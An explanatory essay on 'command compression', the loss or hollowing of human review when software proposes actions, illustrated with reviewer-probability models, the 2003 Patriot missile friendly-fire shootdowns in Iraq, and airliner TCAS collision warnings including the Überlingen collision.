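# Command compression: how chains of command shorten when machines propose actions

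## What a chain of command does, and what changes when a machine makes the proposal

Command compression occurs when a machine proposes an action and fewer people examine the proposal for themselves before anyone carries it out. The action may be an air strike, a demand that someone repay a welfare benefit, or the refusal of an insurance claim. Organisations have traditionally sent such proposals through a decision chain, the ordered set of people who propose, check, approve and carry out an action. In armed forces, the decision chain is the chain of command and its staff, the officers who advise a commander but don't command troops. Software now writes many of the proposals that enter these chains. People still approve them, at least on paper, but how much they learn about a proposal first varies widely.

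"Command compression" has no established use, and looser expressions mostly refer to speed. Chains of command began to shorten in this way before the current wave of artificial intelligence (AI). Military cases range from American missile crews in Iraq in 2003 to American targeting in the Iran war of 2026, and civil cases include Australian welfare debts and insurance denials.

### What successive ranks and staff officers add

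Organisations divide up decisions because no single person can take in everything relevant to them. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) traces this view to James March and Herbert Simon, who in 1958 described people as having limited attention, memory and computing capacity. An organisation compensates by splitting a problem into parts and sending each part to someone who can handle it. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) notes that a hierarchy can allocate information, decision rights and responsibility as well as wages.

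Suppose an intelligence analyst proposes to bomb a warehouse. A second analyst may notice that the photographs are eight months old. A legal adviser asks, as the law of armed conflict requires, whether the warehouse is a military objective and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. An operations officer may object that a friendly unit plans to use the road beside the warehouse the next morning. A commander, whose name goes on the order, weighs what they have said and accepts or refuses. The chain has added fresh evidence, a legal opinion, some dissent and a person who must answer for the result. A welfare office works in a similar way on a smaller scale. A caseworker who suspects an overpayment can telephone the employer, a supervisor can read the file, and a tribunal can ask the official who signed the letter to defend it.

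The named approver also matters for accountability. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes Australian military doctrine, which gives command five elements: the responsibility, authority and accountability that a commander has, and the deciding and leading that a commander does. Software can take over much of the deciding, but it can't be tried or punished, so any accountability the chain provides has to rest with the people in it.

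Passing a proposal up a chain of command takes time. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), the economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compare ways of arranging reviewers. They point out that when each successive evaluation adds to the losses from delay, a hierarchy suffers most because each level waits for the one below, while a committee whose members all evaluate at once suffers least. The losses are greater when a competitor may act first, as in a patent race, which is their example, or in war, where the consequences are more severe.

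Russian officers in Ukraine have reportedly failed to decide in time during individual engagements. *The Autonomous Conductor?*, a 2026 article from the Canadian disarmament institute Project Ploughshares, reports that analysts see this failure as one motive for Svod, a system that combines reports from drones, sensors and reconnaissance into one picture for commanders and forward units.

Much military writing on speed goes back to John Boyd, an American air force officer who described decision-making as a loop of observation, orientation, decision and action (the "OODA loop"). Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, argues that the popular reading of Boyd, in which the side that completes the loop faster wins, neglects orientation, the step Boyd emphasized most. In this step, people interpret what they observe in the light of experience, culture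 and new information, and their interpretation shapes the other three steps. A staff discussion that looks like delay may be where orientation happens.

### When software writes the proposal

A decision-support system is software that sorts information and recommends actions but leaves approval to a person. Armed forces use these systems in the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. Civil agencies use them to pick out claims to refuse or debts to collect. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* gives the usual assurance when it asks the American armed services to employ AI as "a tool rather than a definitive decision maker".

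That assurance does not establish how many people examine the matter. When an analyst wrote the proposal to bomb the warehouse, she had already studied the photographs. If software writes it, one fewer person examines the matter, even if every later step stays in place. The next person in line also cannot ask an analyst why she discounted an informant's report, and may receive only a ranked list that shows little besides a score.

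Machine proposals also put pressure on the later steps, because software can produce them faster than a staff can read them, and people may trust it more than they should. In experiments, researchers have measured automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what it fails to flag. Project Ploughshares warns of this bias, particularly under time pressure, and cites the researchers Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey on a related bias toward action, the tendency to act even when doing nothing would turn out better. When the machine recommends a strike, both biases push people toward approving it.

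Reviewers also see only the options they are given. Annett and Giordano (2026) write in *Losing the Loop* that early use of decision-support systems in intelligence and surveillance has already shown how machine-selected options can narrow the apparent choice before human review begins. A reviewer can remove a target from a list, but needs other sources to notice an alternative that was never on it.

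### Removed steps, nominal steps and delegated authority

Command compression takes two forms, removed steps and nominal steps. A removed step is a human check that no longer takes place, for example because the second analyst's post no longer exists or an order drops the legal opinion for a whole class of targets. A nominal step still takes place on paper, but the person does not examine the matter, as when a legal adviser signs a file after reading only the heading.

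Removed steps usually leave traces in orders, budgets and staff lists. Nominal steps are harder to find because the file looks the same as before. An investigator has to infer them from how long each approval took, what the approver could see and how often approvers refused. Refusal rates can mislead, because a rate near zero could mean that the proposals were excellent or that nobody scrutinized them. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates as one sign of who really decides, but warn that subordinates hold back proposals they expect to be refused. Software doesn't hold proposals back for that reason, but its designers may set a threshold so that only high-scoring proposals reach a person.

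Delegated authority differs from command compression. An order gives a lower rank the power to approve, which shortens the chain without any machine. Western armies have long favoured this approach, called mission command, which Hepworth and colleagues trace to the Prussian army about 150 years ago. The commander states the purpose, the acceptable risk and the intended outcome, and subordinates work out how to achieve it. NATO has made this its overall philosophy of command. A captain who approves a strike under such an order may well examine it more closely than a general would have. Delegation and command compression can happen together, though, so it is wrong to blame the machine for the whole loss if an order or a staff cut caused much of it.

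The definition is hard to apply in some cases because examination comes in degrees. Someone who spends two minutes checking a single coordinate has examined something. A reasonable test is whether the person had the means to reach a different answer and made some use of them. Independent review must also draw on evidence other than the proposal itself, so that it does not repeat the proposer's errors.

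Writers have used several phrases similar to "command compression". "Compressed decision loops" and "compressed kill chains" usually mean that the sequence takes less time. Annett and Giordano use "compressed judgment" for the loss of deliberation at the point of action. They chart it over five levels of autonomy, the lowest being software that assembles data and makes recommendations and the highest being systems that act by themselves. Project Ploughshares uses "cognitive compression" for cases where a commander stays nominally in charge but works within limits that a machine has shaped. The closest phrase comes from *Authority Compression*, in which the blogger genxtechwriter describes sensing, interpretation and recommendation merging into one output that leaves no room for dissent.

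These phrases describe something real, but not how many people examine a proposal. That number can stay the same when a kill chain runs in half the time, and it can fall to zero in a bureaucracy that stays just as slow as before. Command compression doesn't require much autonomy either. A system at the bottom of Annett and Giordano's scale is enough if nobody checks what it recommends.

### Four reviewers who may count as one

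Sah and Stiglitz supply a simple way to see why the number of examiners matters. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, treat an organisation as an arrangement of fallible screens. In their hierarchy two bureaus stand in series, and a project goes ahead only if both accept it. Their 1988 paper extends the result to any number of levels. If each of n reviewers passes a bad proposal with probability q, and their errors are independent, the probability that all of them pass it is

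qⁿ.

The figures that follow are invented. Let each reviewer pass a bad proposal with probability 0.3 and a good one with probability 0.95.

| Independent reviewers | Bad proposals passed, of 100 | Good proposals passed, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 95 |
| 2 | 9 | 90 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 86 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 81 |

Going from one reviewer to four reduces the number of bad proposals that get through from 30 in every 100 to fewer than one, but four reviewers also block 19 of every 100 good ones. The fourth reviewer helps much less than the second. The second stops 21 more bad proposals and blocks about five more good ones, while the fourth stops about 1.9 more bad ones and blocks about 4.3 more good ones. If good and bad proposals are equally common, the fourth reviewer is worth having only when a bad action does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a good action does good, even before counting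 the reviewer's time. For a bombing, the ratio of harm to good may be far higher. For an action that has to come within seconds, the delay may matter more than everything else.

The arrangement of the reviewers matters as well as their number. Sah and Stiglitz contrast the hierarchy with what they call a polyarchy, in which one acceptance is enough and a rejected project goes to the next reviewer. With the same invented figures, four reviewers in a polyarchy would let through 76 of 100 bad proposals. An organisation that allows a refused proposal to go to a different approver works partly like a polyarchy, even if its chart shows a hierarchy.

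There is also a reasonable argument for shortening a chain. In the 1988 model, the best number of levels falls when each evaluation costs more or when the incoming projects are better. If software produces better proposals than the analysts did, fewer checks may be appropriate. This argument depends on evidence about the quality of the proposals, which somebody has to collect before the checks are removed.

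The formula also holds only if the reviewers' errors are independent. If all four reviewers read the same machine summary, and it omits the one fact that would expose a bad proposal, all four are likely to miss the problem. In the extreme case, where they all make the same errors, 30 of 100 bad proposals get through, as they would with a single reviewer, but the organisation still waits for four signatures.

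A mixed case is probably more realistic. If the four reviewers share a single verdict on half of the bad proposals, and that verdict is wrong 30% of the time, but they judge the other half independently, about 15 of 100 bad proposals get through (0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 0.8). Adding a fifth or even a tenth reviewer would hardly change that number, because 15 get through on the shared verdict alone. Two reviewers with separate evidence would do better, letting through nine.

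Adding a second computer system may not solve the problem. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) observes that more contributors do not necessarily bring more independence, since different systems may reuse the same data or inherit the same framing. It adds that one well-supported analysis may leave a shorter route to the decision that is easier to inspect.

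### What gets lost on the way up

All-human chains of command have a version of the same fault. In *Organizations*, first published in 1958, March and Simon (1993) call it uncertainty absorption, meaning that each level passes on its conclusions but not the evidence behind them. An analyst with a blurred photograph and a doubtful informant might report a "probable depot", which becomes a "depot" by the time the commander is briefed. Nobody has lied, but the commander can't tell that there was ever any doubt.

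Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in the working-paper version of *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, reason that nobody communicates perfectly what they know, so two people who can each process a given amount of information are not equivalent to one person with twice the capacity. In their formal model, each level tells the next only whether it accepts a project. The higher level is useful because it evaluates the project afresh, so a superior who sees only the lower level's approval adds no protection.

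A decision-support system can do most of the absorption in one step, before anyone has seen the evidence. It takes in intercepted calls, images and old records and produces a name with a score. In an all-human chain, the analyst remembers the blurred photograph and can mention it if someone asks. With software, the only record of it may be stored data that a reviewer has to know about, have access to and find time to open.

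Hill describes how the loss can occur even when everyone does their job well. An analyst writes a careful assessment, an AI system summarises it accurately, a manager turns the summary into a briefing, and an executive approves. The assumptions, the uncertainty or a colleague's dissent may weaken at every stage even though no one makes an error. Hill calls this "qualification attrition" and distinguishes it from shortening, since a one-page summary can keep the crucial caveat and a long report can leave it hard to find. He offers a theory, with no measurements of how often such losses occur.

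Others see machine condensation as a benefit. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, propose that AI condense field data as it moves up the decision chain and send concise guidance back down. They treat unequal information between ranks as a pillar of mission command. They have a point, because no commander could read everything. But the people who approve an action may not know what the condensed version leaves out. *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance* describes some practitioners who do know that their valuation models handle uncertainty imperfectly. They add their own cautious judgement, drawing on experience of factors the models do not specify, such as oil prices and tax policy. A newcomer given a list of targets or debts may have no such experience.

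### Who really decides

Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over the decision. Aghion and Tirole built a model of how the two come apart. A superior and a subordinate face several possible projects, and at the start neither knows what each would yield. The superior becomes informed with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. An informed superior picks the project she prefers. If she is uninformed and he is informed, she accepts his proposal, because by choosing blindly she would risk something worse. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability

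(1 − E)e.

Suppose a machine replaces the subordinate and e is 0.9 (the figures are again invented). If the superior is informed about 60% of proposals, the machine's real authority is 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.36. If she is informed about only 10%, it rises to 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, even though her right to refuse is unchanged.

Her loss depends on how well the proposer's choices suit her. Aghion and Tirole use α for the share of her best possible result that she can expect from the subordinate's favourite project. Leaving aside the cost of her own effort, she can expect E + (1 − E)eα of that best result. If α is 0.8, also an invented figure, her expected share falls from 0.89 to 0.75 when E falls from 0.6 to 0.1.

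In the model, it is rational for a superior to approve a proposal without knowing whether it is right. She puts less effort into checking when the subordinate is more often informed and when his interests are closer to hers. A busy officer therefore has a sound reason to stop checking a machine that is usually right, even without automation bias. Overload and urgency also reduce checking. A superior with more subordinates can give less attention to each. When a decision must come soon to be of use, she investigates only briefly, or not at all if she trusts the proposer enough.

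Some of the model's other assumptions do not fit machines well. In Aghion and Tirole's model, light supervision has a benefit because a subordinate whom the boss rarely overrules has more reason to search for good projects. Software does not search harder when its users trust it, so an organisation that stops checking its proposals may give up control and only save time.

The model also assumes that an uninformed superior does no worse, on average, by accepting a proposal than by doing nothing. But a wrong air strike or a false debt can be much worse than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole note in a footnote that if one of the projects would harm the superior, and she can verify what the subordinate tells her, she can withhold approval until he discloses information that rules the harmful project out. An approver uses this power when she demands proof that the warehouse is not in civilian use.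 An approver who cannot demand that proof, or has no time to read it, has formal authority but little real control over the decision.

### Minutes for each proposal

An outsider can seldom observe whether an approver was informed, but can more easily estimate how much time the approver had. Suppose, again with invented figures, that ten reviewers each work 12 hours on a batch of 1,000 proposals. They have 120 hours in total, or 7.2 minutes per proposal. This is a maximum, because it leaves no time for meals, meetings or difficult cases and assumes that only one person reviews each proposal. If four people must examine every proposal separately, each has 1.8 minutes per proposal. Giving every proposal half an hour with one reviewer would require 42 reviewers.

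The time per proposal falls to 3.6 minutes if five of the ten reviewers are dismissed, or if all ten stay and software doubles the number of proposals to 2,000. An investigator who knows only that reviewers had 3.6 minutes cannot tell which happened. To separate the two causes, the investigator needs the number of reviewers and the number of proposals, both before and after the system arrived.

How well a reviewer can examine a proposal depends on access to the evidence as well as time. Two minutes may be enough for a clear case when the underlying evidence is on the screen, but an hour helps little if the reviewer can open only the summary.

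### The questions for each case

Any suspected case of command compression raises the same questions. Which human steps did the organisation lose, and did they disappear or remain in name only? Which of these losses did the machine cause, and which came from staff cuts or from orders that moved authority to a lower rank? Whom did courts, inquiries or superiors hold responsible, or was there a responsibility gap, in which people helped cause the harm but none of them meets the conditions for blame? When the organisation later changed its procedures, did it bring back someone with independent evidence, or did it only require an additional signature?

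## Patriot missile crews in Iraq, 2003

During the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Each time, the battery's software had reported an incoming missile, and the people responsible for checking that report had little other information to check it against.

Patriot is a mobile, ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles. Typically three operators work in the engagement control station, the system's only crewed part. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026) describes two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer classifies each radar track, queries it for identification and recommends what to do, and an operator decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, the computer carries out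 the whole sequence, including firing, unless an operator halts it.

John Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the logic of the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley is a US Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air defence systems. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the radar picture is more cluttered and mistakes are more likely, and when the Army fielded it in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles came in too fast for people to manage each engagement directly. By Hawley's account, the Army came out of the war trusting the mode too much, then shortened crews' training and staffed the stations with less experienced people.

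### The Tornado

The Patriot batteries' job in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence department, notes that the batteries had no assigned role against aircraft. But they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions.

Early on 23 March local time (still 22 March in London), a Tornado with a crew of two was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, a Patriot radar picked up the aircraft, and the software compared its flight profile with stored criteria for anti-radiation missiles. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide instead of the known threat from Iraq, and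 the descending Tornado met them. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.

A system called identification friend or foe (IFF) should have corrected the mistake. The battery sends a radio query and a friendly aircraft answers with a code. Coalition aircraft used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and an encrypted one, Mode 4. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement, but the Tornado did not answer the battery's query. The British board concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display, so the airmen had no reason to follow the procedure for a failed IFF. The battery could not try Mode 1 because nobody had loaded the codes, though a power failure might have disabled that mode too.

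The crew had about one minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. Without a data link, they also lacked a wider picture of the airspace. The rules of engagement let them fire in self-defence, and they did. The board judged that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

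### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, batteries began keeping their launchers on standby. Hawley explains that the software could then stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". Commanders apparently wanted a second look before any launch.

Pilots had already grown wary of Patriot. *Machine Failing* (2024) recounts that two days after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the battery. Nobody was hurt. UPI (2003) reported that Lieutenant Nathan White, a Navy pilot, wrote in his last e-mail home that avoiding Patriots was one of his top concerns.

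On 2 April White was flying his F/A-18 near Karbala, in central Iraq, on the way back to its carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) is based on the summary that US Central Command, which ran the war, released 20 months later. One battery reported an Iraqi missile to its command centre, which accepted the report. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also reported a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery itself. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

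Accounts differ on whether a person made the final decision to fire. The Post reports that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, and *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) also states that people made the final decision in both shootdowns. According to Hawley, the battalion's tactical director gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The director had forgotten this or never knew it.

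Central Command's wording fits Hawley's version better. According to the passage quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", two interceptors launched, and the staff had violated the proper procedures for obtaining that status. The summary did not explain the violation.

Hawley also questions whether the software mistook White's aircraft for a missile at all. He attributes the track to electromagnetic interference rather than a real object. The interceptor's own seeker then searched for the nonexistent missile and found the F/A-18. *Machine Failing* describes how such "ghost tracks" arise when Patriot radars close to one another follow the same aircraft. If that happened here, the second battery's report did not independently confirm the track, because operating two radars near each other had helped create the error.

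### Which checks failed, and why

The clearest example of a removed step is the decision to fire on the F/A-18, which, according to Hawley, nobody made. The standby order was supposed to add a human check, but because of the launcher setting, an order to prepare caused the system to fire. The tactical director thought someone still had to decide whether to shoot, but the software no longer included that step.

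Battalion headquarters took no effective part in the Tornado case because of a supply failure, which left equipment missing, and a self-defence rule, which was an ordinary delegation of authority. The software gave the crew a wrong proposal that they already had to judge alone, but it did not cause headquarters' absence.

The crew's own check of the IFF result added almost nothing, because the software had already counted the lack of a reply as a sign of a hostile missile. Waiting could have led them to a different answer, but the British board found that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. American policy required "positive human control" of such weapons without clearly defining it, and Hawley observed that officials would count a person sitting at the console as enough.

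Training contributed to the shootdowns. The British board found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado were fully trained, but that their training had concentrated on generic threats and neglected false alarms and threats specific to Iraq. The US Army's inquiry criticised "rote drills". Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated. The general who asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley is unsure what training would be adequate, since people are poor at watching a machine that is nearly always right.

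*Machine Failing* argues that more experienced operators probably could not have reduced the risk much, because the IFF problems left them little time or information to overrule the software. This seems too pessimistic for the Tornado, given the British finding about waiting. A crew that had practised on false alarms might have used more of the minute it had. In the F/A-18 case, the operators' doubts would have helped only if they had arisen before the order to make the launchers ready.

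The equipment faults went well beyond one broken transponder. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed "very poorly" throughout the campaign, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also found that the air defence systems could not reliably share or match tracks, which could leave a Patriot battery "very much alone". *Machine Failing* cites the analyst Paul Scharre, who found that operational tests had revealed the risk of mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but that the Army neither corrected the problem nor taught operators about it. The article blames a development process in which the manufacturer, Raytheon, heard from users only when the design was almost complete.

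### Is there time for a longer chain?

There is a serious case for automatic engagement. The Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they protected. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, with no coalition casualties or damage from those missiles. Despite his criticism, Hawley accepts that a mass missile attack could overwhelm operators who had to handle every engagement themselves. In hromadske's *10 seconds to destroy a missile*, a Ukrainian Patriot operator says his crew has at most ten seconds after a warning to be ready to engage, and sometimes "one second to think". Aviation rules require airline pilots to obey collision warnings at once for a similar reason.

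But the argument assumes that the track is a missile, which is what the crew has to establish. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30-day campaign, while Patriot crews engaged ballistic missiles nine times. Suppose the software recognised every real missile and mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile (an invented rate). It would have produced about four false alarms alongside nine true ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been wrong. At one sortie in 1,000, false alarms would have outnumbered true ones by more than four to one. By Hawley's count, two of the 11 actual engagements were against friendly aircraft.

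The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also had a minute to decide, much longer than the time the Ukrainian operator describes. They believed a missile was aimed at them, so waiting would have felt dangerous, and it would have been dangerous if the missile had been real. The F/A-18 is the harder case because the operators thought they faced a ballistic missile, for which seconds matter.

Several of the missing safeguards, though, would have taken no time during the engagement. Planners could have narrowed the criteria for identifying missiles to fit the Iraqi threat, delivered the Mode 1 codes and routed returning aircraft away from the batteries. Commanders could have made sure the tactical director knew what "ready" would do. A short chain of command at the moment of firing depends heavily on this kind of preparation.

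### What changed, and who answered for the deaths

After the second shootdown the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without specific permission for each engagement, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of combat, since permission would often come too late to stop a ballistic missile. Luckily, no more ballistic missiles arrived. The Air Force still held the authority to fire when he wrote in 2017.

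This change put someone outside the battery back into the chain of command. The air commanders who coordinated the airspace were better placed than the crew to know where friendly aircraft were, but the value of their permission depends on data links that the Defense Science Board found missing. The board asked for repairs to Mode 4, safe return corridors for aircraft, better sharing of tracks, and software, displays and training that would give operators more control.

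The Army upgraded software, adjusted displays and added oversight of engagement decisions. It also put incidents like those of 2003 into its training and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley reports that the Army did not make the training substantially longer, and that crews still moved on before they became proficient. Similar errors kept appearing in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script.

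The British changes dealt more directly with evidence. The head of RAF Strike Command called for every aircraft to check its IFF with a control authority after take-off, and for a cockpit warning of any type of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was carrying out these recommendations.

Nobody faced charges or discipline over the Tornado. Central Command's investigators found no negligence by the crew, who had followed the existing rules, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). For the F/A-18, a Central Command spokeswoman told the Post that "no disciplinary action was warranted". Hawley, however, writes that an Army board recommended a general officer's reprimand for the tactical director, for failing to terminate the engagement after launch. Both statements can be true if the Army never acted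 on the recommendation, but Hawley does not say whether it did. He thought the reprimand was unwarranted and that the board was judging in hindsight. White's father, who did not want the soldiers punished, said that the missiles destroyed the aircraft less than ten seconds after launch. That would have left the director very little time to doubt the track and stop them.

Other people had received warnings, so it is hard to call this a responsibility gap, even though the crews did what the Army had taught them. Hawley had set out the dangers of automated air defence in a 1992 paper, and a technical specialist on the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. The published findings criticise the criteria, the training and the missing codes without naming anyone who should answer for them.

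### The automatic mode since 2003

According to the Congressional Research Service, the US Army no longer uses Patriot's automatic mode because of past friendly-fire incidents, though the system still has it. Ukraine may use it. Tyshchenko (2025), in *Ukraine's Air Force explains why Patriot systems have become less effective*, quotes an air force spokesman, Yurii Ihnat, as saying that Patriot "operates in automatic mode when engaging ballistic missiles". Ihnat was explaining why manoeuvring missiles are hard to intercept, so he may have meant only that the system automatically calculates where to meet the missile, while a person still decides whether to fire.

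A crew using other equipment made the same kind of mistake in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that its crew had identified as an anti-ship cruise missile (TWZ, *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*). Navy investigators blamed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment, according to Seck (2025), in *Five minutes of chaos*. The case closely resembles the Patriot cases in training and equipment, but it is not clear evidence of command compression.

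Without the automatic mode, a human must decide whether to fire. Against a ballistic missile, the operator may have only a second or two, and in that time can do little more than accept the computer's classification. The Ukrainian operator says newer tools detect missiles earlier and give his crew slightly longer to decide.

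## Airliner collision warnings: a chain shortened on purpose

Airline pilots normally have to follow air traffic controllers' instructions, except in the last minute before a possible collision. If a warning system on the aircraft issues an instruction to climb while the controller is ordering a descent, the pilots must climb. Regulators deliberately removed the controller from this decision, and they had unusually good reasons for letting a machine bypass a human superior. Lack of time was only one of them, since the Patriot crews in Iraq had about as little time and their short chain worked much worse.

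### How TCAS chooses a manoeuvre

Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of controllers on the ground. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) traces the American requirement to carry such a system to two collisions over San Diego and Cerritos, California, in 1978 and 1986 respectively.

TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, every five seconds at first and every second when the threat is greater. Each reply contains the other aircraft's altitude, and the time it takes to arrive gives the distance. TCAS uses the replies to estimate the time to closest approach. For two aircraft heading straight at each other, this is the distance divided by the closing speed, so if they are six nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots, they have 24 seconds.

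The first warning is a traffic advisory, a spoken "traffic, traffic" that prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft. Wagner (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, notes that pilots are told not to manoeuvre on this warning alone. If the danger grows, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as to climb, descend or level off. *dump1030* (2023), a paper on decoding the radio signals, gives the threshold for this advisory as about 25 seconds before closest approach, though it is longer at cruising height.

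To choose the instruction, TCAS projects a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming the pilot takes five seconds to react, and picks the direction that leaves more vertical distance between the aircraft. It then picks the gentlest instruction in that direction that achieves a required minimum distance. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the minimum is 400 feet and stopping the climb would not be enough, so TCAS tells the pilot to descend at 1,500 feet a minute rather than 2,500.

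When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate by radio. The unit with the lower transponder address selects its manoeuvre first and sends the other "do not climb" or "do not descend". On 10 July 2026 an Iberia Airbus and an Air Europa Boeing were flying towards each other at 36,000 feet off the Canary Islands. According to *TCAS-Alarm über dem Atlantik* (2026), TCAS alarms sounded in both cockpits, the Airbus descended 500 feet, the Boeing climbed 400 feet, and both continued safely.

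Katz and colleagues cite modelling that suggests TCAS cuts the risk of a collision by a factor of about 8 if one of the aircraft has it, and by a factor of about 62 if both have it and both crews respond. The larger benefit therefore depends on two crews obeying it without consulting each other. The rate of mid-air collisions among passenger jets fell almost a hundredfold between 1970 and 2025, to about one in 650 million flight hours, although better air traffic control and training contributed too.

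### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

In an earlier incident, on 31 January 2001, a Japanese controller confused two Japan Airlines flights and told the wrong one, a Boeing 747, to descend. TCAS told the 747 to climb, but its captain followed the controller. The other aircraft, a DC-10, descended as TCAS instructed. They missed each other by little more than 100 metres, and the 747's last-second dive injured about 100 people.

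Seventeen months later the same conflict killed 71 people over Überlingen in southern Germany. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructs the last minutes and gives times in UTC, two hours behind local time.

At 21:30 a Tupolev at 36,000 feet, flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board, reported to the control centre in Zurich. A Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with a crew of two had just reached the same height on a crossing route. From about 21:33 the Tupolev's crew could see the Boeing on their TCAS display and were trying to work out where it was.

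At 21:34:30 the Boeing's copilot handed over control and went to the lavatory. Twelve seconds later both crews heard "traffic, traffic". At 21:34:49 the controller told the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet. The message took nearly eight seconds, and as it ended the Tupolev's pilot pushed the control column forward.

At the same moment, 21:34:56, the two TCAS units issued the instructions "descend" to the Boeing and "climb" to the Tupolev. The Boeing's captain switched off the autopilot about two seconds later and descended. In the Tupolev, the copilot, who had no official duties on this flight, pointed out the instruction to climb. The captain, an instructor in the right-hand seat, replied that the controller "is guiding us down". The pilot flying briefly pulled back on the column, but at 21:35:03 the controller repeated his order to descend and the descent steepened. The controller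 also told the crew that the Boeing was on their right, when it was on their left.

At 21:35:19 the Boeing's crew told Zurich that they were making a TCAS descent. At 21:35:24 the Tupolev's TCAS called for a faster climb, and the copilot objected again. The aircraft collided eight seconds later at 34,890 feet.

Either instruction alone would probably have kept them apart. If the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, the descending Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. If both crews had followed TCAS, they would have moved in opposite directions. Seeing the other aircraft did not help. The Tupolev's commander said he had the Boeing in sight almost a minute before the collision, and the Boeing's copilot saw the Tupolev with 27 seconds left.

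The Tupolev captain's choice was understandable, because the controller had spoken first and pilots are used to obeying controllers. But the controller was not told of either TCAS instruction until the Boeing's crew reported theirs, 13 seconds before the collision. The BFU named the controller's late intervention and the Tupolev's descent against its TCAS instruction as the immediate causes. It also found the international and national rules on TCAS "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory".

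The controller was working alone because his colleague had gone to rest, which managers had tolerated for years on quiet nights. Staffing, not TCAS, had removed that human check. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, accepted the criticism of its training and safety management. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide.

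### The rule that the machine's instruction prevails

In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for common flying rules, made explicit that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. Under guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association, the crew disconnects the autopilot, follows the advisory promptly, tells the controller about any departure from instructions, and returns to the assigned height once the system announces that the conflict is over. Once controllers know that a crew is responding to an advisory, they must stop giving that aircraft instructions to keep it apart from others.

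The software changed as well. According to a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) booklet, version 7.1 of TCAS is better at reversing an instruction when both aircraft are climbing or both are descending, as at Überlingen. Version 7.1 also replaced the unclear instruction "adjust vertical speed" with "level off".

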